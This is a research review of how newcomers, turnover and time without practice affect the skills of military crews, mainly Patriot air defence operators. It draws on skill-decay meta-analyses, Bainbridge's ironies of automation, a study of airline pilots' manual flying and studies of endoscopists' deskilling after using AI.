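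A study by Beland and Quester, summarised by RAND, found that US warships with more newcomers spent less time free of equipment failures serious enough to harm their missions. It covered three classes of ship on deployments between 1981 and 1986, and compared ships with relatively few newcomers (one standard deviation below the average) with ships that had relatively many (one standard deviation above). With more newcomers, the share of failure-free time fell from about 74% to 66% in the Knox class, from 76% to 63% in the Spruance class and from 56% to 46% in the Adams class.

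The captain's time in command mattered too. In the Knox class, ships whose captains had served 21 months were free of serious failures about 73% of the time, against 68% for those whose captains had served six. The gap was much wider in the Adams class, at 69% against 33%. So replacing a leader may disrupt a team more than replacing someone more junior, which would make the tactical control officer's short stay in a Patriot crew especially harmful.

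These effects are large, but they concern the condition of machinery, not decisions in battle. RAND also describes the newcomers as people with less than a year in the Navy. The measure therefore reflects inexperience as much as turnover, since an experienced sailor who had just joined the ship would not count as a newcomer.

The link between experience and performance was much weaker in tanks. Scribner and colleagues analysed 1,131 firing results from the US Army's tank training centre in Germany in 1984. Their estimates, reproduced by RAND, imply that doubling a gunner's time in position was associated with a score only about 1.6% higher. A gunner with two years in position would score about 3% more than one with six months. For the tank commander, the effect was about half as large and could have been chance. Total time in the Army made no detectable difference for either. Doubling the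 gunner's AFQT score, by contrast, was associated with a firing score about 15% higher.

Tank gunnery resembles the procedural side of Patriot work, since the crew finds a target, aims and fires in a practised sequence. The small effect suggests that people become good at such drills fairly quickly. The effect of aptitude can also depend on the equipment. Horowitz and colleagues report that higher AFQT scores went with much better gunnery on the older M-60 tank but made almost no difference on the newer M-1, perhaps because its controls were easier to understand. They warn against concluding that aptitude no longer matters, since the way the Army assigns soldiers to jobs can hide its effect.

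The effect of replacing a crew member may depend on that member's role. In a study of 477 parachute drops by C-130 transport aircraft, accuracy improved with the co-pilot's total flying hours and with the navigator's hours over the previous 60 days. The co-pilot's recent hours and the navigator's career total had no significant effect. The pattern was similar in three-soldier Army signal teams searching for faults in a radio system. The test score of the soldier at the relay station, between the two terminals, predicted the team's result, while the other two soldiers' scores made little detectable difference.

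The same signal teams also had to set up the system within a time limit. In the signal tests, each additional high-scoring soldier raised the chance of success by about eight percentage points, so a strong member helped even when the others were weaker. This conflicts with the claim by Hawley and colleagues that a team is no more able than its least effective member. Experience made a bigger difference in the signal tests than in the Patriot study. At the middle of AFQT category IIIA, 63% of teams from working units were predicted to succeed, against 40% of teams fresh from school. A drop of one category lowered the unit teams' predicted success rate by 16 percentage points.

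None of this isolates the effect of a crew's time together. An experiment could do so by comparing crews of equally experienced operators, some that had served together for months and others formed that day. The 2005 RAND review lists no such experiment for any service, and Orvis and colleagues did not analyse how long crews had served together.

Commercial aviation suggests that crews do not always need to be stable. Airlines routinely pair pilots who have never met, and they fly safely because both know the same procedures and have trained to share information and question each other. Hawley and colleagues recommend similar training for Patriot crews. Two well-trained strangers could probably run a normal Patriot shift. They would be more likely to make a mistake when a track looked wrong and one had to challenge the other within seconds, though this is a judgment rather than a measured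 result. A newly formed crew may also have to certify again, however skilled its members are.

Turnover might still matter mainly because it lowers the crew's experience. If so, a replacement with two years at another battery would do little harm. Horowitz and colleagues describe a case that fits this explanation, in which the Military Sealift Command runs Navy supply ships with smaller, more experienced civilian crews. These crews were a third of the usual size and cost 60% less, yet their ships were available more often than similar ones with uniformed sailors. A Patriot cabin crew cannot shrink much further, so the equivalent there would be to fill the existing seats with more experienced people.

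### The Ukrainian crews of 2023

In January 2023 the US Army began teaching 65 Ukrainian soldiers to use Patriot at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in a course of about ten weeks. If novices had learned the system in that time, that would be strong evidence against Hawley's estimates.

Carberry reports in *Ukrainians a 'Quick Study' on Patriot System; U.S. Army Taking Notes* that Ukraine had hand-picked the soldiers who trained on Patriot. They were among its most educated soldiers and had extensive knowledge of air defence and experience in a combat zone. Ukrainian forces had long operated similar systems, such as the Soviet-designed S-300, and the trainees already understood layered defence and the differences between cruise missiles, ballistic missiles, drones and aircraft.

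The course was also unusually intensive. About 20 American instructors, working with nearly as many interpreters, taught concurrent courses on air battle management, launchers, radar and maintenance. Each of the 65 soldiers could concentrate on part of the system, and not all were learning to fight the air battle. The programme began with a standard script, but the Ukrainians soon designed their own scenarios from tactics they had seen Russian forces use, and they changed some of the crew positions. Afterwards they joined other Ukrainian air defenders at another site in Europe to check that the donated batteries worked together.

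Ten weeks at 60 hours a week is 600 hours, a small fraction of Norman's 5,000. But that figure covers all relevant practice, and a Ukrainian who had spent several years on the S-300 would already have had most of those hours. A senior leader at Fort Sill told Carberry that a soldier with a solid foundation in missile defence does not find it very difficult to move to another system. He thought the Army might be able to train its own soldiers faster when it introduces new equipment. That seems reasonable for operators who already have that foundation.

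The case fits equally well with the view that experience transfers from one system to another and with the RAND finding that able people learn faster, so it doesn't show that experience matters less. Ukraine had chosen its trainees for both experience and ability, and they were also going back to a war, which gave them a reason to work hard that few students have. To separate these influences, the Army would have had to put an equally able group without air defence experience through the same ten weeks and give both groups the same test.

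Combat results are only a rough check on crew skill. Ukraine reported in May 2023 that it had used a Patriot to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, within weeks of receiving its first batteries. This shows that the training was good enough for crews to operate the system against a difficult target. It is weaker evidence of their judgment, because Patriot's computer handles most of the steps in such an engagement.

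The Ukrainians' previous system, the S-300, may itself have been an advantage. The Fort Sill leader said that it required more manual calculation and that Patriot gave operators much more help in deciding when and how to engage. Hawley and colleagues asked in 2006 whether air defenders need to learn on less automated equipment before supervising a highly automated system. The soldiers at Fort Sill happened to have done so, and they learned quickly. S-300 veterans know how aircraft and missiles behave, but they would still have to learn how Patriot mislabels them and when it is likely to report a missile that does not exist.

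## How skills fade when they are not practised

The Ukrainians who arrived at Fort Sill had presumably used their air defence skills recently. An American sergeant who returns to a Patriot cabin after a year as a platoon sergeant is out of practice, and an Israeli reservist may have been a civilian for several years. How much skill they retain depends on what they learned, how well they learned it and how long they have been away. Psychologists have studied skill loss for more than a century, mostly with tasks much simpler than an air battle.

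### Measuring the loss

Most studies of skill decay follow one plan. Researchers train a group of people, test them at the end of training, leave them without practice for a retention interval and then test them again. Some studies count errors and others count seconds, so reviewers convert the change to a common scale, the effect size d:

d = (average score at the retest − average score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

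The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If a class of operators averages 80 points at the end of a simulator course, with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 points six months later, d is −1, a drop of one standard deviation.

Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, calculates that a skill loss of one standard deviation takes an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 16th. That person performs worse than 84 in every 100 people did when training ended. Someone who finished training at the 90th percentile would fall to about the 61st.

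*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) reported an effect size (d) of −1.4 after more than a year without practice. This puts the average participant at about the 8th percentile of the original group, below 92 in every 100 people. The paper describes the average participant as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, which is easy to misread as an 8% loss of skill. The effect size also doesn't show whether that person could still do the job, because that depends on how far above the required standard they were to begin with. A loss of one standard deviation would cause most of a class that had only just passed to fail, but a class that had finished far above the standard could still pass.

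A retest that averages many attempts also understates the loss, because people relearn as they take it. In 1906 the psychologist Swift described teaching himself to type over 50 days, stopping for more than two years and then practising again for 11 days. People in such early experiments usually performed worse at first than when they had stopped, but regained the skill faster than they had originally learned it. For a Patriot crew the first attempt matters most, since there is no warm-up before a real engagement.

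Some people also never come back for the retest. In one study that Tatel included, 13,176 people took the test at the end of training but only 726 took the first retest. Others return but work more slowly to avoid mistakes, which makes their accuracy look intact. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) lists flaws in how such studies are designed, measured and analysed, and argues that these flaws make it harder for researchers to model skill decay in military and other work.

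### The forgetting curve

People generally forget fastest soon after practice stops, and more slowly later. One common formula for this pattern, associated with the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, is:

P(t) = P₀(1 + bt)^(−c)

- P(t) is performance after a time t without practice.
- P₀ is performance at the end of training.
- b sets how soon forgetting takes hold.
- c sets how steeply performance then falls.

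Let P₀ be 100, meaning everything the person gained from training, and measure t in months. With b = 1 and c = 0.34, the person keeps 79% of the gain after one month, 62% after three, 52% after six, 42% after a year and 33% after two years. The loss slows over time, from 21 points in the first month to only about eight in the whole of the second year.

These values of b and c are illustrative, not measurements of Patriot operators. They give a halfway point of about six and a half months, which matches the largest recent review's estimate for tasks scored on accuracy.

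Psychologists have two main explanations for the loss. One is that the memory of a skill weakens without use. The other is that later learning interferes with it, so that a person follows the newer habit. If interference matters, the loss depends on what operators do while away from the cabin as well as on how long they are away. Someone who has spent a year on a different weapon, or on different Patriot software, might make more mistakes than someone who has spent it in a desk job.

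### What the reviews found

In a meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues pooled 178 results covering 8,719 people, after discarding 11 outliers, and grouped them by length of time without practice. They found no loss within the first day. The average effect size (d) was −1.01 for intervals of one to seven days, −0.65 for one to three months and −1.27 for more than a year (the abstract gives −1.4 for the last figure). People do not recover skill between the first week and the third month, so the smaller loss at one to three months must come from comparing different tasks and different people. Only three results covered intervals of more than a year, while more than half covered intervals of a week or less.

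Wang and colleagues (2013) limited their review to training programmes in organisations and to laboratory studies meant to apply to them. Tatel reports that only eight articles appeared in both reviews. Wang and colleagues found a d of −0.08 straight after training and −0.71 after 90 to 180 days, and had no data beyond that.

The newest and largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), is the journal version of Tatel's dissertation and covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It includes only skills with a physical component. The average loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month for accuracy, and by 0.06 for speed and for scores that combined the two. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, in speed after 13 months and in combined scores after 11 months.

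The table compares the three reviews at the intervals that matter most to a unit with rotating personnel. The Tatel figures are predictions of accuracy.

| Review | Skills covered | d after three to six months | d after a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur and colleagues | Mental and physical | −1.39 (7 results) | −1.27 (3 results) |
| Wang and colleagues | Mental and physical, relevant to organisations | −0.71 | No data |
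| Tatel | Physical procedures only | −0.48 to −0.72 | −1.18 at 12 months |

If the estimates are taken at face value, an average person who goes six months without practice falls to between the 8th and the 24th percentile of the group that finished training. The figure for any one task could lie outside that range. In Tatel's analysis, the length of time without practice accounted for only about 14% of the variation between studies in how much accuracy people lost. The kind of task, the quality of training and the way researchers ran the test presumably explain much of the rest.

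The effects of long absences are the hardest to judge. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main analysis, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel also fitted a straight line to the data. The line predicts that people keep 52% of their gain in accuracy after six months, 20% after a year and 5% after 15 months, and that after two years they perform worse than before they trained. The two-year prediction cannot be right for most skills. Tatel tried curved functions too, but for accuracy they implied that people improved at some point without practising.

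The forgetting curve above and Tatel's line give the same estimate at six months, but at a year the curve leaves 42% of the gain from training and the line leaves 20%. By either estimate, the operator has lost more than half of the gain. An army that wants to return a former operator to a crew after a year away would need to know which estimate is closer, but the published data are too limited to show this.

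### What speeds or slows forgetting

In the review by Arthur and colleagues, performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, with an average d of −1.15 against −0.75. These values put the average person at about the 13th percentile for mental tasks and the 23rd for physical ones. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed mentally during the break, which helps most with mental tasks. An operator who thinks through air battles while away from the console might therefore lose less judgment than these figures imply.

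Tatel's work offers some support for this difference between physical and mental skills. Applying the method used by Arthur and colleagues to studies from before 1999, but keeping only physical skills, Tatel found a loss of accuracy after a week or less of −0.13 instead of −1.01. The two sets of studies also differ in other ways, so the mental content of the tasks may not explain the whole gap. But the moderate losses in the 2025 review are probably a better guide to an operator's handling of the switches than to the operator's judgment about a track.

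The evidence on complexity is less clear. Trainers commonly assume that people forget a long procedure faster than a short one, and arithmetic supports them. If a soldier has a 97% chance of remembering each step, the chance of completing five steps without an error is 86%, and for 30 steps it is 40%. Yet Tatel found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones. Both may be true, because a soldier who forgets one step fails a pass-or-fail test but loses little on an average score. The steps of a complex task may also be connected in a way that helps people reconstruct one they have forgotten, which is harder with a list of arbitrary switch settings.

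Researchers also disagree about whether people retain fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight checks, better than continuous work, such as tracking a target or solving a problem. In older experiments, people kept continuous skills better. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, but suspected that their result was distorted because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental ones. In Tatel's data, continuous skills lasted better on combined scores, but there was no real difference on accuracy alone. Fighting an air battle is both continuous and mental, so this research supports no firm prediction about how well that skill lasts.

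Arthur and colleagues summarise earlier reviews which concluded that feedback slows forgetting, but they could not test its effect themselves. A person who sees at once that a step has gone wrong can correct it and remember the correction. Patriot operators get quick feedback when they bring a launcher to the wrong state, but they may get none when they misjudge a track that turns out not to matter.

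#### Learning past the standard

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without error, five more attempts count as 50% overlearning. Earlier reviewers called overlearning the most important influence on retention. Its effect was small in the data gathered by Arthur and colleagues, but only 30 results included information on it, and the amounts of extra practice were similar across those results.

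The forgetting curve shows why extra practice ought to help. If an operator must score 80 to be safe on shift, and b and c are as before, one who leaves training at 100 falls below 80 after about four weeks. One who practises until reaching 120 stays above 80 for about ten weeks, so a starting score one-fifth higher more than doubles the safe period. This assumes that both operators lose the same proportion of their skill over any given time, which nobody has shown for air defence.

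When everyone finishes training without errors, an accuracy test cannot distinguish someone who has just mastered the task from someone who mastered it weeks ago. Arthur and colleagues cite the psychologist Harry Bahrick, who found that people with earlier experience retained more even when everyone had scored the same at the end of training. So a warrant officer with eight years on Patriot and a lieutenant fresh from a 12-week course might perform equally well in the same exercise, but six months later the lieutenant would probably have lost more skill.

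Ability may also affect how much people remember. In a Navy experiment that Arthur and colleagues describe, sailors worked at their own pace through courses in electricity and electronics until they had mastered the material. After a break of 18 to 34 days, the more able sailors remembered significantly more. In much other research, it is unclear whether able people remember better or just learned more to begin with, because they learn more in the same time.

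#### Occasional practice and realistic tests

Even infrequent practice appears to slow the loss of accuracy. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month, and infrequent practice reduced the monthly loss by about 0.06. It made no clear difference to speed. Tatel also found that people lost accuracy more slowly on real-world tasks, including military and transport tasks as a group, than on laboratory ones. Averages that include laboratory tasks may therefore overstate how quickly soldiers lose accuracy.

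People remember best when the test resembles the training. In the review by Arthur and colleagues, the average d was −0.94 when researchers kept the place and procedure the same and −2.07 when they changed them. This was the largest effect of any factor they examined, but only four results came from changed conditions, compared with 174 from unchanged ones. The principle plausibly applies to Patriot crews, who may train on scripted battles in a simulator and then have to fight under different airspace rules, with real aircraft and faulty data links. An operator who still does well in the simulator could do much worse in an unfamiliar theatre.

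### The Army's prediction method

In the 1980s the US Army Research Institute used findings like these to develop the User's Decision Aid, which lets trainers estimate, without running an experiment, how quickly soldiers will forget a particular task.

The trainer answers ten questions about the task. Two cover whether the soldier has a job aid, such as a checklist, while doing the task and how good it is. Four cover the task's structure: the number of steps, whether they have a fixed order, whether the soldier can tell from the task itself that each step has gone right, and whether there is a time limit. Three cover mental load, including how many facts the soldier has to memorise and how hard they are to remember. The last covers physical control.

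Each answer is worth some points. The trainer adds them up and finds the total in a table, which gives the share of soldiers likely to do the task correctly after a given number of months without practice, up to a year. A commander can also choose the lowest acceptable share and use the table to see the month by which a refresher is due.

Bringing a Patriot launcher from standby to operate, for example, takes few steps and little memorisation, and the console displays the launcher's new state. The task should score well on the Army's questions, and most soldiers should still be able to do it after months away. However, the method covers only whether soldiers can carry out the procedure, not whether they remember the danger of doing so in automatic mode while the system holds a hostile track.

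Recognising a false missile track would score badly on almost every question, because the operator must decide quickly, without time to consult a manual, must recall many facts about how the radar behaves, and often gets no sign that the judgment was wrong. However, the method does not really fit this task, because a trainer cannot count the steps in a judgment that has no agreed sequence. The method works best for the procedures that Patriot crews already practise most.

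### The skills of a Patriot crew

*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019) has the best list of the skills Patriot crews need to retain. Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, observed nine training sessions and reviews, and identified six main skills. The study is independent of Hawley's team, although it draws on that team's writing. It shares an author and a sponsor with the earlier work of Graves and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

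The interviewers asked soldiers to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission, from one (least) to eight (most). An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with an average of 6.9. Difficulty combining critical information into a picture of the situation came second, at 5.6. Identifying tracks averaged only 3.8, because most soldiers thought the standard procedures and cross-checks made it manageable. The soldiers also ranked automation bias, the habit of accepting the system's recommendation without thinking it through, near the bottom.

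Warrant officers worried more about automation bias than the others did. The groups were too small for a statistical comparison, but Drzymala and colleagues suggested that people who know the system better are more aware of the danger. If so, operators whose knowledge has faded may be the least likely to notice that they trust the automation too much.

The table sorts the six skills by how fast they are likely to fade. Drzymala and colleagues did not measure decay, so the order is inferred from research on other tasks. The table splits system operation in two because handling the console and understanding it are different kinds of skill.

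| Skill | In the cabin | Likely loss without practice |
|---|---|---|
| System operation: handling the console | Switch actions, changing settings | Slow for short actions, faster for long sequences of settings |
| Crew resource management | Sharing work, speaking up, covering for each other | Unclear, and a new crew has to rebuild part of it |
| Vigilance | Staying alert through a long watch | Unclear, since fatigue and boredom also affect it |
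| System operation: understanding the system | Knowing why the system behaves as it does | Slow in veterans, fast in recent trainees |
| Situational awareness | Combining tracks, messages and orders into one picture | Fast, partly because the local facts go out of date |
| Interpretation | Reading a track's behaviour and spotting a wrong label | Fast |
| Decision-making | Choosing to fire, hold or ask | Fast for unfamiliar cases, slower for drilled ones |

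The top row has the best support, because short physical procedures resemble the tasks in Tatel's review. The rating for interpretation is based mainly on the gap Arthur and colleagues found between mental and physical tasks. Tatel's finding about complex tasks and the older experiments on continuous skills both count against it. If those results carry over to air defence, a well-trained operator might still be able to spot odd tracks after forgetting the exact order of switch actions they rarely use.

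Which prediction holds probably depends on expertise. A veteran who understands how the parts of the system fit together can work out a forgotten detail from the rest, but someone who has only memorised that a certain message means a certain setting cannot. Soldiers told the interviewers that learning to interpret the system's behaviour took a good deal of training beyond certification. They had learned much of it on their own, especially during deployments, when they had time and access to the equipment. The 15 serving operators in the study averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience and the eight trainers averaged 13, so the two groups could forget at quite different rates.

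An operator's knowledge can go out of date during time away, even if they forget nothing. Each theatre has its own airspace rules, threats and chain of command, and orders change. Soldiers described learning their part in the wider battle as a continuing task. When Drzymala and colleagues asked which single skill would help most, six of the 31 answers concerned acquiring and memorising knowledge, which soldiers linked to how much they had to read to stay current.

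A decline in vigilance is the hardest to attribute to lack of practice, because attention also flags within a single shift, however recently someone has practised. Drzymala and colleagues note that crews find vigilance hard to practise outside a deployment, because they seldom monitor the system for long periods at home. A test given months after crews last practised would have to separate lost skill from ordinary tiredness.

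### How close the evidence comes to air defence

The Patriot studies by Orvis, Graves, Drzymala and their colleagues do not directly measure how skills fade, which would require testing the same operators at the end of training and again after months without practice. Orvis and colleagues did not retest anyone after a break. Soldiers who used the decision-making trainer built by Graves and colleagues rated their own skills before and after the session, and reported significant improvement in six of 11 areas. Those ratings show how much soldiers thought they had improved that day, but do not measure what they could do later.

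Supervising a simulated automated plant in a laboratory is closer to a Patriot crew's work than typing or juggling is. In an experiment by the psychologist Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, 25 volunteers learned to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which ran automatically until something failed. Seventeen of them returned after eight months without practice. Overall they controlled the system about as well as before, which the researchers had not expected. When faults were complex, they seem to have kept up their performance on the main task by doing secondary tasks less well.

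This is the best evidence that supervisory skill can last, and it should temper any claim that Patriot operators lose their judgment within weeks. But the volunteers had trained extensively, and a third of them did not return. Operators of a life-support system can also tell fairly quickly whether a repair has worked, and they face no enemy. The volunteers' shift of effort away from secondary tasks would be dangerous in a Patriot cabin, where one such task might be the radio call that identifies a friendly aircraft.

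Research on weapons skills is less encouraging. Tatel cites Henik and colleagues (1999), who found that tank crews' knowledge of how to operate the gunner's position or a missile launcher declined without practice, and that simple refresher exercises often failed to restore it. Medicine is a closer match in one respect, because resuscitation, like a missile engagement, is rare and urgent. In a study by de Ruijter and colleagues (2014), also cited by Tatel, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certifying.

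The Army may already hold better data. Drzymala and colleagues examined historical evaluation records from Patriot training, though their paper does not give the results. If such records include dates, researchers could match each crew member's scores with the time since the last exercise and estimate a forgetting curve for the console itself. They would have to allow for crew changes and for practice just before an evaluation.

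Such a study would also need a separate retention interval for each skill. A tactical control assistant who sits at the console every day may have rehearsed a launch last week but last dealt with a false track a year ago, so the interval for handling false tracks would be a year.

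## Why duty at an automated console gives little practice

An operator can lose skill while on duty at the console, because the computer does most of the work that would exercise the operator's judgment. The best-known explanation is in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants.

### The work that automation takes away

Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as many tasks as possible and leaves the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires the manual skill to steady the process and the knowledge to diagnose the fault. People acquire both by doing the routine work that the machine now does.

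An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. According to Bainbridge, an operator who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner again, and will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet an operator usually has to take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal running. A plant with frequent alarms gives its operators daily practice, but the most successful automated systems rarely need a person to intervene. Bainbridge concludes that these systems may need the most spending on training.

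She also foresaw a problem that would take a generation to appear. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand, and were "riding on their skills". Their successors would have no such skills. In air defence, Hawley belongs to the earlier generation, as he was an officer with the older Nike Hercules and Hawk missiles in the early 1970s. A soldier who joined a Patriot unit in the 2020s has probably never worked on a less automated system.

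Automation can therefore cause trained people to lose a skill and prevent new people from acquiring it. Bainbridge's paper supports its argument with a few experiments but does not measure either effect. Hawley and colleagues drew on her work when they applied the idea to air defence in 2005, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### From a quiet watch to a late decision

Real engagements are rare. Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements by Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so many crews probably went through the war without firing. Suppose a crew stands 300 eight-hour watches during a year abroad, or 2,400 hours. If a track that gives real reason for doubt appears once a fortnight and takes two minutes to resolve, the crew gets 52 minutes of practice at that judgment in the year. The frequency and duration are assumptions, but the total would still be small if both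 were several times higher.

Crews at an automated console spend most of their time watching. In a 2004 email about the mistaken shootdowns of the previous year, Major General Michael Vane, the commanding general at Fort Bliss, asked, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He described the crew's duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied attention during monotonous watches since the 1940s. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cites his work for her claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for longer than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Hawley and colleagues give the same limit, citing later research.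 In most such experiments detection declines and then levels off, so "cannot" is too strong, but most of an eight-hour shift comes after the first half hour.

Managers have often tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A complete log from a Patriot cabin therefore does not prove that anyone was thinking about the air picture.

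Crews are unlikely to overlook a false missile track, because the system presents it as a threat. They are less likely to notice that they have lost track of events during a long watch. An operator who has been following events knows which aircraft are nearby, which data links have been unreliable and what the neighbouring batteries have reported. Bainbridge notes that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this kind of knowledge, whereas a Patriot crew may have half a minute to make a decision.

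Operators also come to trust the computer during these quiet hours, because they rarely see it make a mistake. If it mislabels one track in 5,000 and an operator sees 1,000 tracks during a tour, there is an 82% chance that the operator will see no mistakes in that time. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which automation did more harm when it failed if it had previously been more reliable. They also cite research showing that trust recovers slowly after a failure, so an operator who does see a mistake may become too suspicious.

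Hawley and Mares describe a Catch-22 in which an operator who trusts the machine cannot easily check it. Bainbridge argues that nobody can follow a fast computer's calculations in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

When something goes wrong, people who have been monitoring a process tend to notice later and take longer to act than people who have been controlling it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to understand the situation again before deciding whether to intervene.

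Hawley and colleagues separate this loss of situation awareness from skill decay. An alert, well-trained operator can regain awareness given a few minutes, but one who has forgotten how false tracks behave needs more training. A crew with little to do also talks less, and Hawley and colleagues warn that its members may be out of practice at working together when they suddenly have to.

### What deployment adds and removes

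Deployment gives a crew some experience that a simulator cannot. The operators use live equipment and see real aircraft, data link faults and delays in getting an answer from higher headquarters. They learn which routes airliners follow and when friendly patrols return, which later helps them notice an unusual track. They also stand the long watches that crews seldom practise at home. This is consistent with what soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues, that they learned much of the system on their own during deployments.

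Most of the traffic is friendly or neutral, the computer usually labels it correctly, and the crew may get no feedback on the few tracks it can't identify with confidence.

Crews on deployment also have less freedom to train. A control station on alert has to show the real air picture, so its crew cannot switch it to a simulated battle whenever they like. Soldiers coming off shift need sleep and have other duties, and a long scenario designed to fool them would take time from both. Hawley writes that neither routine training nor long periods of supervisory duty reliably maintain the skills that extreme situations require. He reports that crews still had incidents like those of 2003 during tests of Patriot software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. He does not name the tests or say how often this happened.

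Crews under regular attack, such as Ukrainian crews since 2023, get far more practice than crews on quiet duty. But when they engage a ballistic missile in automatic mode, they mostly practise monitoring, and each success adds to their trust in the system. In combat, operators learn to doubt the system only when it makes a mistake and the crew finds out.

A year on watch would therefore probably make an operator better at handling the console and more familiar with the local airspace, but worse at dealing with a false track. Neither Hawley's team nor Drzymala and colleagues report testing the same crews before and after a deployment, so the evidence has to come from other professions.

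### Airline pilots

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation during arrivals, landing approaches and climbs away from abandoned landings, and counted significant errors.

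The pilots controlled the aircraft fairly well, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. During arrivals they almost never strayed off course. They missed 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot and 15% when flying entirely by hand, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route, and had them navigate by radio beacons. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automation was "flat-out intellectual work". All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly in this early in their careers, but none still practised it. Seven flew past or wide of the point where they should have abandoned the landing, or announced that point in the wrong place. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the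 approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The last test most resembles what a Patriot crew faces. The researchers introduced faults in the instruments and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify them. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but only 11 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty reading away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of them did so at least four times. They had noticed the problem, but many could not work out what it was or what to do about it.

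Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than other pilots. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which does not prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one. Scripted drills for Patriot crews could have the same weakness.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors. This suggests that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep more of their skill, but it could also mean that less able pilots find it harder to stay interested.

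The study probably measures skill loss in trained people, but only indirectly, because Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and relied on the pilots' own accounts of their earlier training. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to point out mistakes, some of which a normal crew would have caught.

Casner and his colleagues describe an older experiment that measured skill loss directly. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported training pilots to a set standard and testing them again after four months without flying. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls held up well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their memory for procedures and their mental calculations declined significantly. Casner's pilots were weak in the same kinds of skill, although they had flown an average of 623 hours in the year before their test. This supports the view that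 a busy job under automation can affect skills much as a long absence does.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most prominent recent evidence comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Newer equipment uses AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. To see whether unassisted performance changed, it compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with examinations done without it in the three months afterwards.

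In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones, which count adenomas and cancers.

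| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors found adenomas in about one-fifth fewer of their patients, a fall that is unlikely to be chance. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, so the fall measures loss in trained people. But they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI during the second period. They probably began to search the screen differently, rather than forgetting in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Pedersen and colleagues mention an eye-tracking study in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping.

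The Polish result also has other possible explanations. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre in the UK that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier (comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients also differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

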